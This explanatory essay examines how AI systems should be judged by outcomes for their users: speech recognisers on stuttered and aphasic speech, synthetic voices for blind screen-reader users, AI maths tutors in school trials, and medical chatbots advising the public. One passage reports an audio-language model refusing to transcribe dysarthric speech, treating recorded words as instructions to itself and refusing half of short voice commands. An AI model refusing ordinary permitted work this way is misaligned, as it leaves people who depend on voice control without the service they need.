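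The word error rate also depends on what the tester decides the speaker said. Suppose a person who stutters says "I I want the the red one". A verbatim reference transcript keeps all seven words, while a cleaned one, which researchers call "intended", has the five words "I want the red one".

| Transcript | Rate against the cleaned reference | Rate against the verbatim reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
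| I want the red one | 0% | 29% (2 deletions out of 7) |
| I I want the the red one | 40% (2 insertions out of 5) | 0% |

Someone dictating an email wants the first transcript. A clinician assessing a stutter, or aphasia (a loss of language ability, usually after a stroke), wants the second, because they are trying to count the repetitions. If the tester uses the cleaned reference, a recogniser that removes more of the repetitions gets a better score but is less useful to the clinician.

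In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) found that 40 people who stutter generally rated cleaned transcripts as more useful, while 30 speech-language pathologists preferred verbatim ones for assessment and planning therapy. They also reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech, fewer than 20% of which reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with clinicians. About 59% of the papers on recognition aimed to produce cleaned transcripts, often without stating that goal.

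In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters by running 11 recognisers on 3,430 recorded segments of stuttered English and scoring each against both references. These are the five that did best on the cleaned reference. NVIDIA made all of them except Whisper, which is from OpenAI.

| Recogniser | Rate, cleaned reference | Rate, verbatim reference | Verbatim rank of 11 |
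| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% | 3 |
| Transducer | 23.8% | 28.3% | 6 |
| FastConformer | 25.6% | 25.5% | 4 |
| CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% | 1 |

A clinician who chose by the cleaned score would pick Canary and get 22 errors per hundred words, when the fifth-placed system would have given them 17. The difference seems to arise because Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already written, which tends to smooth out repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps them. Smoothing can also badly distort what was said. When one person said "I had therapy" with several repetitions, Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

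Unlike in the invented example, the two rankings agree closely across all 11 recognisers, with a rank correlation of 0.86, because the worst systems are bad at both jobs. But buyers usually choose among the top few, and among the top five the correlation between the two error rates is −0.14, so the cleaned score is almost no help to a clinician choosing among them.

Fluent speakers also hesitate and repeat themselves, so the problem affects general benchmarks. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) found that Whisper's word error rate on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, was 5.7% or 7.3% depending only on the reference transcript. On AMI, a set of recorded meetings, they attributed about 60% of Whisper's errors to style. That figure may be too high, because they counted as content errors only the words of the cleaned reference that were missing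 from Whisper's transcript. They attributed all other errors to style, which would include any words Whisper made up.

### Impaired speech and invented text

Recognisers still do much worse for people whose speech is impaired. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) tested them on recordings of people with aphasia and healthy older adults describing a picture in Dutch. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 38.4% for the people with aphasia and 25.0% for the healthy adults. A recogniser trained on Dutch did better for both groups, at 24.5% and 12.0%, but its error rate was still about twice as high for people with aphasia. That average is a poor guide for any one patient, because the recogniser's error rates for individuals with aphasia ranged from 1.3% to 54.9% and were higher for those with more severe aphasia.

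Newer models that take in both sound and text can fail in a new way, by refusing to transcribe a recording. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested several of these models on dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because of poor muscle control. When the prompt included clinical information, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without it. It treated the recorded speech as an instruction to itself, and refused 52% of the short commands that people had recorded for digital assistants. Each refusal is a complete failure for a person who depends on voice control, whatever the model's average error rate.

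Some recognisers also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found invented text in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. The rate of invention was higher in recordings with long pauses, which are common in aphasia. The 2026 paper also cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

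Invented sentences barely affect the word error rate. If one in a hundred 50-word transcripts gains an invented ten-word sentence, that adds ten errors in 5,000 words, or 0.2 percentage points. Two reference transcripts for a benchmark of talks or meetings could easily differ by that much. For a silent recording, the rate is undefined because the reference has no words to divide by.

For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) collected text that seven leading recognisers invented when transcribing company earnings calls in English, with speakers from 27 countries. Annotators listened to 3,611 segments and marked any text that had no counterpart in the sound. They found some in 21% to 44% of the transcripts, depending on the recogniser. The researchers had picked segments on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates are far above everyday ones and can't be compared with the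 1%. Much of the invented text was harmless filler such as "thank you" or "okay". For every recogniser, though, a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant.

Invented text turned up in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Models with lower error rates also didn't always invent text less often. Canary-1B-Flash had by far the highest error rate, 110.5%, but invented text less often than three of the other models. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe verbatim, invented text least often but had only the third-lowest error rate.

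*CrisperWhisper* (2024) also shows that developers can reduce the problem. It reports that its model produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings of people with aphasia that Koenecke and colleagues had analysed, though the model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The developers fixed the repetition by deleting any word that lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

### Where the word error rate still works

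The word error rate suits people who correct a transcript by typing, because each error takes roughly one edit to fix. Kafle and Huenerfauth mention this case, though they also cite a finding that correcting a recogniser's captions can take longer than typing them from scratch. Whether correction saves time depends on how accurate the recogniser is, and the word error rate is a sensible way to check that.

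Word error rate is also useful for comparing systems that are far apart. The common tests of 1987 used accuracy to separate approaches that differed substantially, and a recogniser with a 70% error rate on stuttered speech is no use to anybody. In 2000 and 2001, paid users planned trips by talking to systems built by eight research groups. Sanders and Le, in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on Performance*, found that word error rate was correlated with other measures of how those sessions went.

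When systems have similar word error rates, the rate needs to be calculated against a reference transcript that suits the user, and usually reported alongside other measures. A 2022 study cited by Lu and colleagues found that word error rate and a measure of similarity in meaning together fitted experts' ratings of disordered speech better than either did alone. Lu and colleagues' score, SITAR, grades each error by whether it affects only the wording, changes how a listener would understand the sentence, or changes what happens as a result. They trained it on severity grades that language models had helped to produce, so a buyer would want it checked against the judgments of the people who will use the transcripts.

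An easier addition is to count errors in the important words separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compares automated agents that negotiate prices with freight carriers by phone. It reports the ordinary word error rate and the rate for sums of money alone, because mistakes in those words cost money. A hospital could do the same with drug names, doses and the word "not", but it would still have to ask its clinicians whether those were the right words. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the standard scores had little correlation with the risk that clinicians assigned to errors in medical conversations.

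## Synthetic speech: natural voices and blind screen-reader users

Screen readers let blind people use computers by turning text into speech. Developers usually judge a synthetic voice by how human it sounds, but many people who listen to one all day care more about clarity at high speed and a fast response.

### The mean opinion score

In the standard test, listeners hear recordings of a voice and rate how natural each one sounds, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating is the mean opinion score. Although people produce the score, this is still technology assessment, because the listeners normally judge single sentences and don't use the voice to get anything done.

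Naturalness tests may instruct listeners to overlook mistakes. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voices that speak Pashto, has native speakers rate naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations" and measures intelligibility separately. Separating the two is sensible, but a buyer who sees only the mean opinion score for naturalness can't tell whether the voice pronounces names correctly.

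In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers of speech research to treat naturalness scores with care. What counts as natural depends on the listener and the context, and scores from separate listening tests aren't comparable. The basic test has also become saturated, so it often fails to distinguish good voices from one another. Many papers aim at a general-purpose voice and show only that its score went up, which Cooper and colleagues call the "no use case" use case. They write that language learners should help evaluate voices meant for them. By the same reasoning, blind listeners should help evaluate voices for screen readers.

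### What a screen reader needs from a voice

A screen reader is a program that speaks what is on the screen. JAWS and NVDA do this on Windows, VoiceOver on Apple devices and TalkBack on Android. The user moves through menus, links and text with the keyboard or by touch, and the program speaks each item in turn. It can also speak each letter as the user types.

Sighted people can skim a page, but screen-reader users have to hear it in order, so many of them turn up the speed. People normally talk at 120 to 180 words per minute, and some experienced users listen at 500. A 3,000-word report takes 20 minutes to hear at 150 words per minute and under seven at 450.

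Podsiadło and Chahar (2016), in *Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss*, describe what screen-reader users want from synthetic speech. Both worked at Google, where the screen reader TalkBack accounted for 33% of the speech requests that Google's software handled on the device. They recruited 90 daily screen-reader users in England, the United States and Spain, 71% of them completely blind, and held 14 focus groups. Participants cared most about intelligibility, including at high speeds, and then about delay. The researchers tried to establish how much delay was acceptable, but participants said they would notice any delay.

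For someone who waits to hear each letter and makes 10,000 keystrokes a day, an extra 50 milliseconds per keystroke adds about eight minutes a day, or some 30 hours over a working year.

The focus groups also liked natural-sounding voices, as long as the naturalness didn't make them slower to respond or harder to understand. Experienced users preferred consistently robotic speech to speech that is meant to sound human but sometimes doesn't.

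### Three ways to build a voice

The oldest screen-reader voices use formant synthesis, which generates speech from rules about the acoustics of the human voice rather than from recordings. These voices sound robotic, but the program can shorten every sound cleanly when the user raises the speed.

Concatenative voices join fragments of recorded human speech. A diphone voice stores the transitions between neighbouring sounds, while a unit-selection voice picks the best-fitting fragments from a large collection. These voices sound more human at ordinary speeds, but each join can leave a small flaw, and the flaws come closer together as the speech gets faster.

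Neural voices use networks trained on recordings instead of replaying them. In a common design, one network turns the text into a sequence of speech sounds, a second predicts the acoustic pattern of those sounds, and a third generates the audio. This computation takes time, so the first sound may come later than it would from a simpler voice.

Pronunciation can also become less consistent. A network that reads the whole sentence can tell the noun "wind" from the verb, which a word-by-word system can't do. But it can pronounce a name correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next. A simple rule-based voice usually makes the same mistake every time, and a regular user learns to recognise it. That may be part of why experienced users value consistency so much.

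### How fast people can listen

Bragg, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, tested 453 volunteers online, 143 of them visually impaired. Participants heard words and short sentences, then picked the word, answered a question or typed what they heard. After six questions, the program raised the speed if every answer was correct, apart from small typing errors, and otherwise lowered it.

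In a study by Bragg and colleagues, visually impaired people could follow 334 words per minute on average, against 297 for sighted people. The gap is smaller than stories about 500 words per minute suggest because the visually impaired participants varied so much. Those under 45 typically had the highest rates, and those over 45 had the lowest, below sighted people of the same age. People who started using a screen reader earlier in life tended to listen faster (r = −0.42 between starting age and listening rate), and the researchers suspected that early exposure mattered more than age itself.

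Seven people, six of them blind, answered every question correctly at VoiceOver's top speed, so the study couldn't determine the fastest speech they could understand. It also used only one voice, so it can't show which kind of voice is easiest to follow.

### Which voices remain clear at speed

*On the Comprehension of Extremely Fast Synthetic Speech* (Trouvain, 2007) compared the German formant voice built into JAWS with a diphone voice. Two blind and nine sighted students heard 100-word texts at seven speeds, from 3.5 syllables per second (about the pace of reading aloud) to 17.5. They rated how much they had understood on a six-point scale.

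The blind students understood the formant voice at every speed, while the sighted students understood only about half at 10.5 syllables per second and almost nothing at higher speeds. Trouvain had expected the diphone voice to do better because it sounded more natural and had better pauses and intonation. But both groups found it harder to understand than the formant voice between 8.8 and 14 syllables per second, and nobody could understand it at 17.5. Trouvain concluded that for some users naturalness is "a hindrance rather than a help".

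Two blind listeners are far too few to generalise from, and both had used that JAWS voice daily for years. But familiarity can't explain why the sighted students also did worse with the diphone voice, since they had hardly any experience with synthetic speech.

*Comprehension of Ultra-Fast Speech* (Moos and Trouvain, 2007) compared formant speech with a sped-up recording of a human voice. Blind listeners understood the formant speech better than the recording, and sighted listeners understood it worse. The blind listeners' result looks like the inverse relation between naturalness and intelligibility that the 1995 study group had in mind. But the blind listeners heard speech at 17 to 22 syllables per second and the sighted listeners at 9 to 14, so some of the difference between the groups may come from speed rather than from the listeners.

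A larger experiment gave a less clear answer. Stent, Syrdal and Mishra (2011), in *On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness*, tested 36 people who had become blind before age seven, using two formant and two unit-selection synthesisers at six speeds from 300 to 550 words per minute. Participants typed out grammatical but meaningless sentences, so they could not guess words from context. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

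The male voice of one formant synthesiser scored above 0.8 at every speed, well ahead of the rest. All four synthesisers still scored at least 0.5 at 500 words per minute. The difference between formant and unit-selection synthesisers could have been due to chance (p = 0.08), so a developer can conclude that one formant voice was excellent, but not that formant voices are better in general. At 350 words per minute, experienced users scored 0.83 and less experienced users scored 0.76. Familiarity with a synthesiser offset some or all of the loss from higher speeds.

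In *Intelligibility analysis of fast synthesized speech* (2014), Valentini-Botinhao, Toman and colleagues cite a test of formant, diphone, unit-selection and statistical voices in which the unit-selection voices were the most intelligible across speeds. They add that the voices came from different speakers and that nobody had reported how each system sped up its speech. Differences in speaker or speed-up method could have affected the ranking.

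Their own experiment used the same speaker throughout and varied how the speech was sped up. They used statistical voices, which learn from recordings as neural voices do but with simpler models. One method imitated hurried speech, using recordings of the same speaker talking fast. Another generated speech at normal speed and then compressed it evenly, which no human speaker does.

Sixteen blind or visually impaired people and 16 sighted people transcribed the German speech. At about one and a half times normal speed, the imitation of hurried speech helped the sighted listeners, and at double speed it did as well as uniform compression. At triple speed, uniform compression was clearly better for both groups. The English test had only sighted listeners, and uniform compression was already better at double speed. Listeners got under 20% of words wrong with it, compared with more than 40% with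 the alternatives. An evaluator who tested only up to one and a half times normal speed would therefore have recommended the wrong method for fast listeners.

### Neural voices in screen readers

These comparisons all predate the neural voices that now get the highest ratings. *Perception of Concatenative vs. Neural Text-To-Speech (TTS)* (Cohn and Zellou, 2020) compared neural and concatenative versions of the same four voices. Listeners rated the neural versions as more human-like, natural and likeable, but identified fewer words from them in background noise. Yet listeners who rated the neural voice as more natural also understood more of what it said. So naturalness ratings can rise with intelligibility for one kind of voice and still mislead someone choosing between two kinds. The experiment did not vary speed, and a voice that is hard to follow in noise is not necessarily hard to follow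 when it is fast.

Delay is probably no longer a strong argument against neural voices. *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility* (Jain, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice that Apple engineers shrank from 73 megabytes to 18 to run on a phone. Its average delay on a recent device fell from 27 milliseconds to 13, while its mean opinion score dropped only from 4.19 to 4.09. Recordings of a real person scored 4.51.

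The team built this voice for accessibility but had 45 native English speakers rate it for the mean opinion score, and reported no test with blind listeners or at high speeds. The test sentences came from dialogues, navigation directions and answers to factual questions. The results show that the voice is quick and pleasant, but they don't show whether it would be clear to a person listening at 450 words per minute.

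Other neural voices become unreliable well below that speed. *VoXtream2* (2026) presents a neural voice with an adjustable speaking rate and reports that it is reliable up to about five to six syllables per second. At one and a half syllables per word, that is 200 to 240 words per minute, compared with the 334 that Bragg's visually impaired participants could follow. A developer might get around the limit by generating speech at a normal speed and compressing it evenly, as Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues did. This would need testing with blind listeners, since their method worked for an older type of voice.

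Some users want the old voices back. In *Eloquence on Android, Talkback Reduced Delay & Your Feedback*, an episode of the Double Tap podcast, Steven Scott and Shaun Preece discuss Eloquence, a formant voice long popular with screen-reader users, which Code Factory is bringing back to Android after a five-year absence. The company has rebuilt it as a 64-bit app and plans to sell it by subscription. A podcast is not evidence of how many people share this preference, but Code Factory evidently expects blind users to pay for a robotic voice on phones that already come with a more natural one.

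### When a natural voice is the better choice

Podsiadło and Chahar found that people who have recently lost their sight, unlike the experts, need time to get used to synthetic speech, prefer voices that sound human and listen at close to normal speed. Sighted people who occasionally use a voice assistant are more like these newcomers than like the experts, so the mean opinion score may be a reasonable guide for them.

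The same person may also want different voices for different tasks. For work, messages and moving around a device, the focus groups wanted efficiency and accepted a robotic voice. For books and news, they wanted natural phrasing, which makes long passages less tiring to follow, and everyone said they used text-to-speech for a book only if there was no audiobook. The National Federation of the Blind (2025) announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes neural voices, to give blind Americans natural-sounding narration for books, newsletters and their own documents, and praised the company's "emotionally rich narration".

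Podsiadło and Chahar's participants preferred neutral reading, even for books, so that they could supply the emotion themselves. In the listening tests, they rated calm, mature voices highest and dramatic ones lowest. The samples were mostly recordings of voice actors, so these ratings help with choosing an actor but not a speech technology. The researchers also tested intelligibility at different speeds, but their paper doesn't report the results.

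### Tests for a screen-reader voice

A developer choosing a voice for this group needs a curve of intelligibility against speaking rate. Here is an invented example.

| | Voice X | Voice Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean opinion score | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Words understood at 175 words per minute | 98% | 94% |
| Words understood at 350 words per minute | 85% | 90% |
| Words understood at 500 words per minute | 45% | 80% |

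Voice X suits newcomers, and voice Y suits anyone who listens at 350 words per minute or more. The meaningless sentences that Stent and colleagues used would work well for this test. Scoring needn't take much manual work, because they found that a fully automatic score agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.98) with one that required manual preparation. The developer should record each listener's age, years of screen-reader use and usual voice, and let them practise with an unfamiliar voice first. Otherwise the test will favour whichever voice they already use.

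Automatic substitutes for listeners are riskier for evaluating screen-reader voices. Developers use models to predict the mean opinion score and run speech recognisers on synthetic speech to estimate its intelligibility, as *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes. Cooper and colleagues warn that the predictors may fail on speech unlike their training data, and speech at triple speed could well be such a case. Blind users also have years of practice that a recogniser lacks.

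Tests should measure delay from the keystroke to the first sound, on the cheap and old devices that people own. The slowest responses matter as well as the average, because a user notices each one. For longer answers, *Audo-Sight* (2026) offers a useful measure, developed for a system that describes surroundings to blind and low-vision people. The measure is the highest speaking rate the system can sustain without a gap, which matters because a fast listener can catch up with a program that is still composing its answer.

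To test pronunciation, the developer should collect names, abbreviations, numbers and menu labels from real screens, put each one in several sentences and count the errors. A word that the voice always gets wrong in the same way probably causes a regular user less trouble than one it gets wrong one time in five, so the developer should count the two kinds of error separately.

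## AI tutors: solving the problem and teaching the student

A mathematics benchmark such as GSM8K scores a language model on whether its answers are right. A student who uses the model to learn mathematics needs to solve problems later, usually without it. A model can score well and still leave the student unprepared, because supplying the answer removes the work through which the student would have learned to find it. An evaluator therefore has to measure how well students perform both with the model and afterwards on their own.

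### A trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. In the autumn of 2023, they ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, assigning them to conditions by chance so that differences in results could be attributed to the conditions.

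Each class was in one of three conditions for four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

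The control group practised with the textbook and their notes. The other two groups also had a chat program that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. One version, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. Its prompt (hidden text the model receives with the student's messages) contained the problem and instructions to act as a tutor and carefully follow the student's instructions. The prompt for the other version, GPT Tutor, also contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. For a problem about parallel lines, the model was to start by asking what the student knew about the lines' slopes.

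| Average mark | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, with the program | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without it | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The figures for the two programs are the control group's average plus the estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had the program. GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. So GPT Tutor probably added no more than two points to exam marks, though it more than doubled practice marks.

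Bastani and colleagues found that students in the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Students in the GPT Tutor group rated their own exam performance higher than students in the control group rated theirs. GPT Tutor would have come out ahead in a satisfaction survey, but the results would not have shown the harm from GPT Base.

### Copied answers

GPT Base was right 51% of the time when the researchers sent it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The evidence suggests that students copied its wrong answers rather than learning wrong methods from them. On problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, GPT Base students lost practice marks, but there was no detectable effect on their marks for the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered their practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning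 did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

The students' messages fit this explanation. In the fourth session, 36% of first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, and another 26% repeated the question. By then, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer. If copying was the problem, a more accurate model would have raised practice marks without reversing the drop in exam marks.

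Both programs ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4's benchmark score could not have helped a school choose between them. Benchmarking the finished programs would have favored the wrong one. GPT Base would have scored around 50% on these problems, and GPT Tutor, which withholds answers by design, close to zero. The 1995 study group worried about this kind of inverse relation between scores and fitness for the user.

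The trial can't show which safeguard protected learning, because GPT Tutor had both the teachers' material and an instruction to withhold answers. Withholding answers may not be the important part. In a later experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on the next test than those who first got encouragement and hints.

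### Other trials

That experiment is one of 52 studies with strong causal evidence that Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found among 1,686 papers. Their review, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), concludes that AI tends to do more for learning as a study aid than as a way of getting assignments done, though neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* Strict selection matters in this field because favourable results can rest on weak research. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 39 studies pooling earlier results on AI in education, all of which were favourable.

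Researchers often report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. GPT Base lowered students' exam scores by about 0.2 SD. Four trials from the Stanford review show how much the results vary.

| Students | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, or ordinary lessons | Maths scores 0.26 SD higher with Gemini |
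| 770 high-school students in Taiwan | The same GPT-4o tutor, with practice problems in an order adapted to the student or in a fixed order | Unaided exam scores 0.15 SD higher with the adapted order |
| 6,997 American pupils in grades 6–8 | A maths practice program with or without an AI tutor | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
| 344 pupils aged 14–15 in England | Studying texts with a chatbot, with notes, or with both | Better understanding and recall with notes, though pupils preferred the chatbot |

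In Taiwan, as in Turkey, the model was the same in both conditions, so its benchmark score couldn't have predicted the difference.

General-purpose chatbots can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with access to AI scored higher on a knowledge test, with an extra gain about a quarter the size of what the other students learned in the session. The advantage remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that result. In an exploratory analysis, gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had the AI draft their essays.

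*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest positive result. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class, with technical help from the researchers. Some built coaching programs that question the student, and others built practice tutors or simulated business clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class with its own results from earlier years.

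Marks on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 SD when they analysed whole classes. The margins of error are wide (0.06 to 0.59 SD and 0.02 to 0.51 SD, respectively), so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change, so a university that judged the tools by its course evaluations would have seen no benefit.

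Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, and most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. But no class in the trial used a standard chatbot for comparison, so the explanation is untested. The students were also older than those in Turkey, used the tools for a full term, and probably had better models.

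### If people will always have the tool

An exam without AI may seem artificial, since few people will have to work without it. The Turkish results partly support this objection, because students with GPT Base earned 42% of the practice marks, compared with 28% for students with only books. Someone who would always have GPT Base and only needed to solve problems like these would be better off with it, regardless of the exam results.

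Bastani and colleagues anticipated the comparison with calculators. They replied that GPT-4 covers a far wider range of skills and is much less reliable, so its users need enough skill to catch its mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the point about reliability has weakened, but the point about range still holds for students. School skills are mostly preparation for other skills, and a pupil who copies the answers about straight lines will meet the same ideas in calculus without understanding them.

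Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the user. It holds for an adult who wants to compare two loans once, for an accountant who could do the sums by hand but has no reason to, and for a person with dyscalculia (a lasting difficulty with numbers) who will rely on a tool for life. The right test for these users is how well they do their own tasks with the tool.

Solving the problem is not enough for a pupil whose next course builds on this one, for a candidate facing an exam without AI, or for anyone who has to take over when the tool fails. The American aviation regulator, for example, has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they keep their flying skills. The same pupil may want only the finished homework in a subject they are about to drop, but want the skill in one they will continue.

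### Scores for teaching

Evaluators have begun to score how a model teaches as well as whether it gets the answer. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compares four tutoring benchmarks, MathDial, MathTutorBench, EduBench and LearnLM, and finds that they share criteria such as addressing the student's specific difficulty and asking guiding questions. ("Scaffolding" is teachers' word for partial help that leaves the student to do the rest.) The paper adds a score for whether the student uses the help or bypasses it, which seems useful given how GPT Base students behaved.

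Developers usually check these scores against experts' opinions. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for maths tutoring that includes images, uses a language model to grade tutors against a list of marking criteria. The model's grades correlate at 0.725 with those of human experts. This is good evidence that the model can imitate an expert's marking, but it doesn't show that students learn more from tutors with higher marks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the research, found that evaluations of teaching quality are common but evidence of human learning is much thinner, especially on whether students retain what they learned or can apply it to new problems.

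Training a model to raise a teaching score can make its teaching worse. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes this for a metric that, like most tutoring rubrics, scores each of the tutor's moves separately and averages the scores. This method cannot detect monotony. Suppose a rubric gives a guiding question 5 points and a worked example 4. A lesson of five guiding questions then averages 5, and any lesson that includes a worked example scores less. The metric in the paper likewise gave its best score to one activity repeated five times.

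*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came close to the check that the 1995 study group proposed. In the study, 2,383 people took a practice version of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test without help. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points and human tutoring by about 7. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them.

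The experts' ratings clearly separated most of the AI tutors, with Anthropic's models near the top, but the learning results did not. Among the 12 tutors that taught both the maths and verbal sections, the differences in learning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.755). The cheapest, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, while GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24.

This is weak evidence that the ratings are worthless. Each tutor had only about 160 sessions, and students' gains varied so much that two tutors' averages could differ by three or four points by chance, which is more than half the total benefit of tutoring. The ratings might still predict smaller differences, or differences in what students remember after a month, which the study did not measure. The study also had no group that practised alone, so some of the benefit may have come from the hour of practice rather than the tutoring.

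Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed partly explains why models with low teaching scores did so well. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds. In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. The researchers did not assign reply times at random, so these links may have other causes, and they found no significant links in the verbal sessions. Reply time is easy to record, but a benchmark of mathematical ability does not measure it.

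A school choosing an AI tutor should compare it with the same amount of practice without AI by testing pupils on new problems, without help, some weeks later. It should also record how often pupils ask the tutor for the answer before trying the problem. If that frequency predicts their test marks, the school can use it to screen the next product before running another full trial.

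## Medical chatbots: exam scores and advice to the public

A medical licensing exam gives the candidate a complete description of each case and usually a short list of possible answers. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams. Someone who feels ill at home has to decide which symptoms to type, make sense of the reply, and then choose what to do, such as going to bed or calling an ambulance. As with the school pupils in Turkey, good answers from the model don't guarantee a good result for the person using it.

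Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches members of the public. They cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. The five options, from least to most urgent, were looking after yourself, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might point to, and their combined lists became the answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache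 on a night out at the cinema. The scenarios included unnecessary details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios, imagining that they had the symptoms themselves. Three groups each chatted with a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

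Everyone said which health service they needed and which medical conditions they considered relevant to that decision. An answer about conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors' lists.

### Where the right answer got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each step.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
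| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average fell by about 26 points when participants rather than the researchers described the case. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ was the weakest model when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, though that lead could be due to chance. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions.

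The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded somewhat less than half the time. The paper's abstract states only that chatbot users did no better than the control group, but on this measure they did worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

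The 94.9% average for the models alone probably exaggerates the gap between them and the participants. The question asked for every relevant condition, but an answer counted as correct if it included one match, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a language model can easily list five.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

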